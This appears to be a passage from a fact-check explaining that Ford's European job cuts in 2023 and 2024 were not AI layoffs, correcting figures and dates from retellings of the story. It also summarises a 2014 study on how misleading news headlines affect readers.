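DW's *Ford to cut 3,800 jobs in Europe, mainly at Cologne HQ* (2023) put the cuts at 2,300 in Germany, 1,300 in the United Kingdom and 200 elsewhere. Ford planned them over three years, so some of the departures may have taken place in 2024, but not all 3,800 were layoffs from that year.

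"Layoffs" is also a questionable word for these cuts. *Ford, Internal restructuring in World* (2023), a record published by the EU agency Eurofound, says Ford intended to reach the total through voluntary programmes. In Cologne and Aachen, the company agreed with employee representatives to rule out compulsory redundancies until the end of 2032. Eurofound filed the cuts under Ford's worldwide workforce, although every job on its list was in Europe, so a writer using the record could easily mistake the number for a global one.

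Most of the jobs were in engineering, but the reasons Ford gave did not involve AI. It cited the move to electric cars, and John Lawler, its finance chief at the time, had complained that engineers in Europe were 25% to 30% less productive than they should have been.

Ford's large European job cuts announced in November 2024 had a different total. Eurofound recorded a plan to cut 4,000 jobs by the end of 2027, including 2,900 in Germany and 800 in the United Kingdom. Ford cited significant losses in recent years, according to DW's *Ford looking to cut thousands of jobs in Europe* (2024). FourWeekMBA's number therefore matches the 2023 plan, but its date matches neither that plan's announcement nor its completion.

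### Misleading headlines above accurate articles

Several retellings of the Ford story had a misleading headline above a more accurate article. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues tested whether readers correct the first impression from a headline after reading the article in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014). Participants read the same articles under different headlines and then answered questions about them.

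One factual article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% in the past year but fallen by 10% over a decade. Some participants saw a headline about the small rise and others saw one about the long decline. The misleading headline made the article's facts harder to remember, but participants still drew sensible conclusions about the burglary trend. With opinion articles, such as one about the safety of genetically modified food, a misleading headline also affected participants' conclusions.

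The experiment suggests that an accurate paragraph further down does not fully undo a headline like BGR's. However, the experiment's headlines misled by emphasising a minor point in the article, whereas "fired" and "AI layoffs" introduce a claim for which the Ford articles have no evidence. Readers might notice an unsupported claim more easily, or they might assume the evidence exists elsewhere. The participants also had the whole article, so the results do not cover people who saw only a headline about Ford in a search result or on social media.
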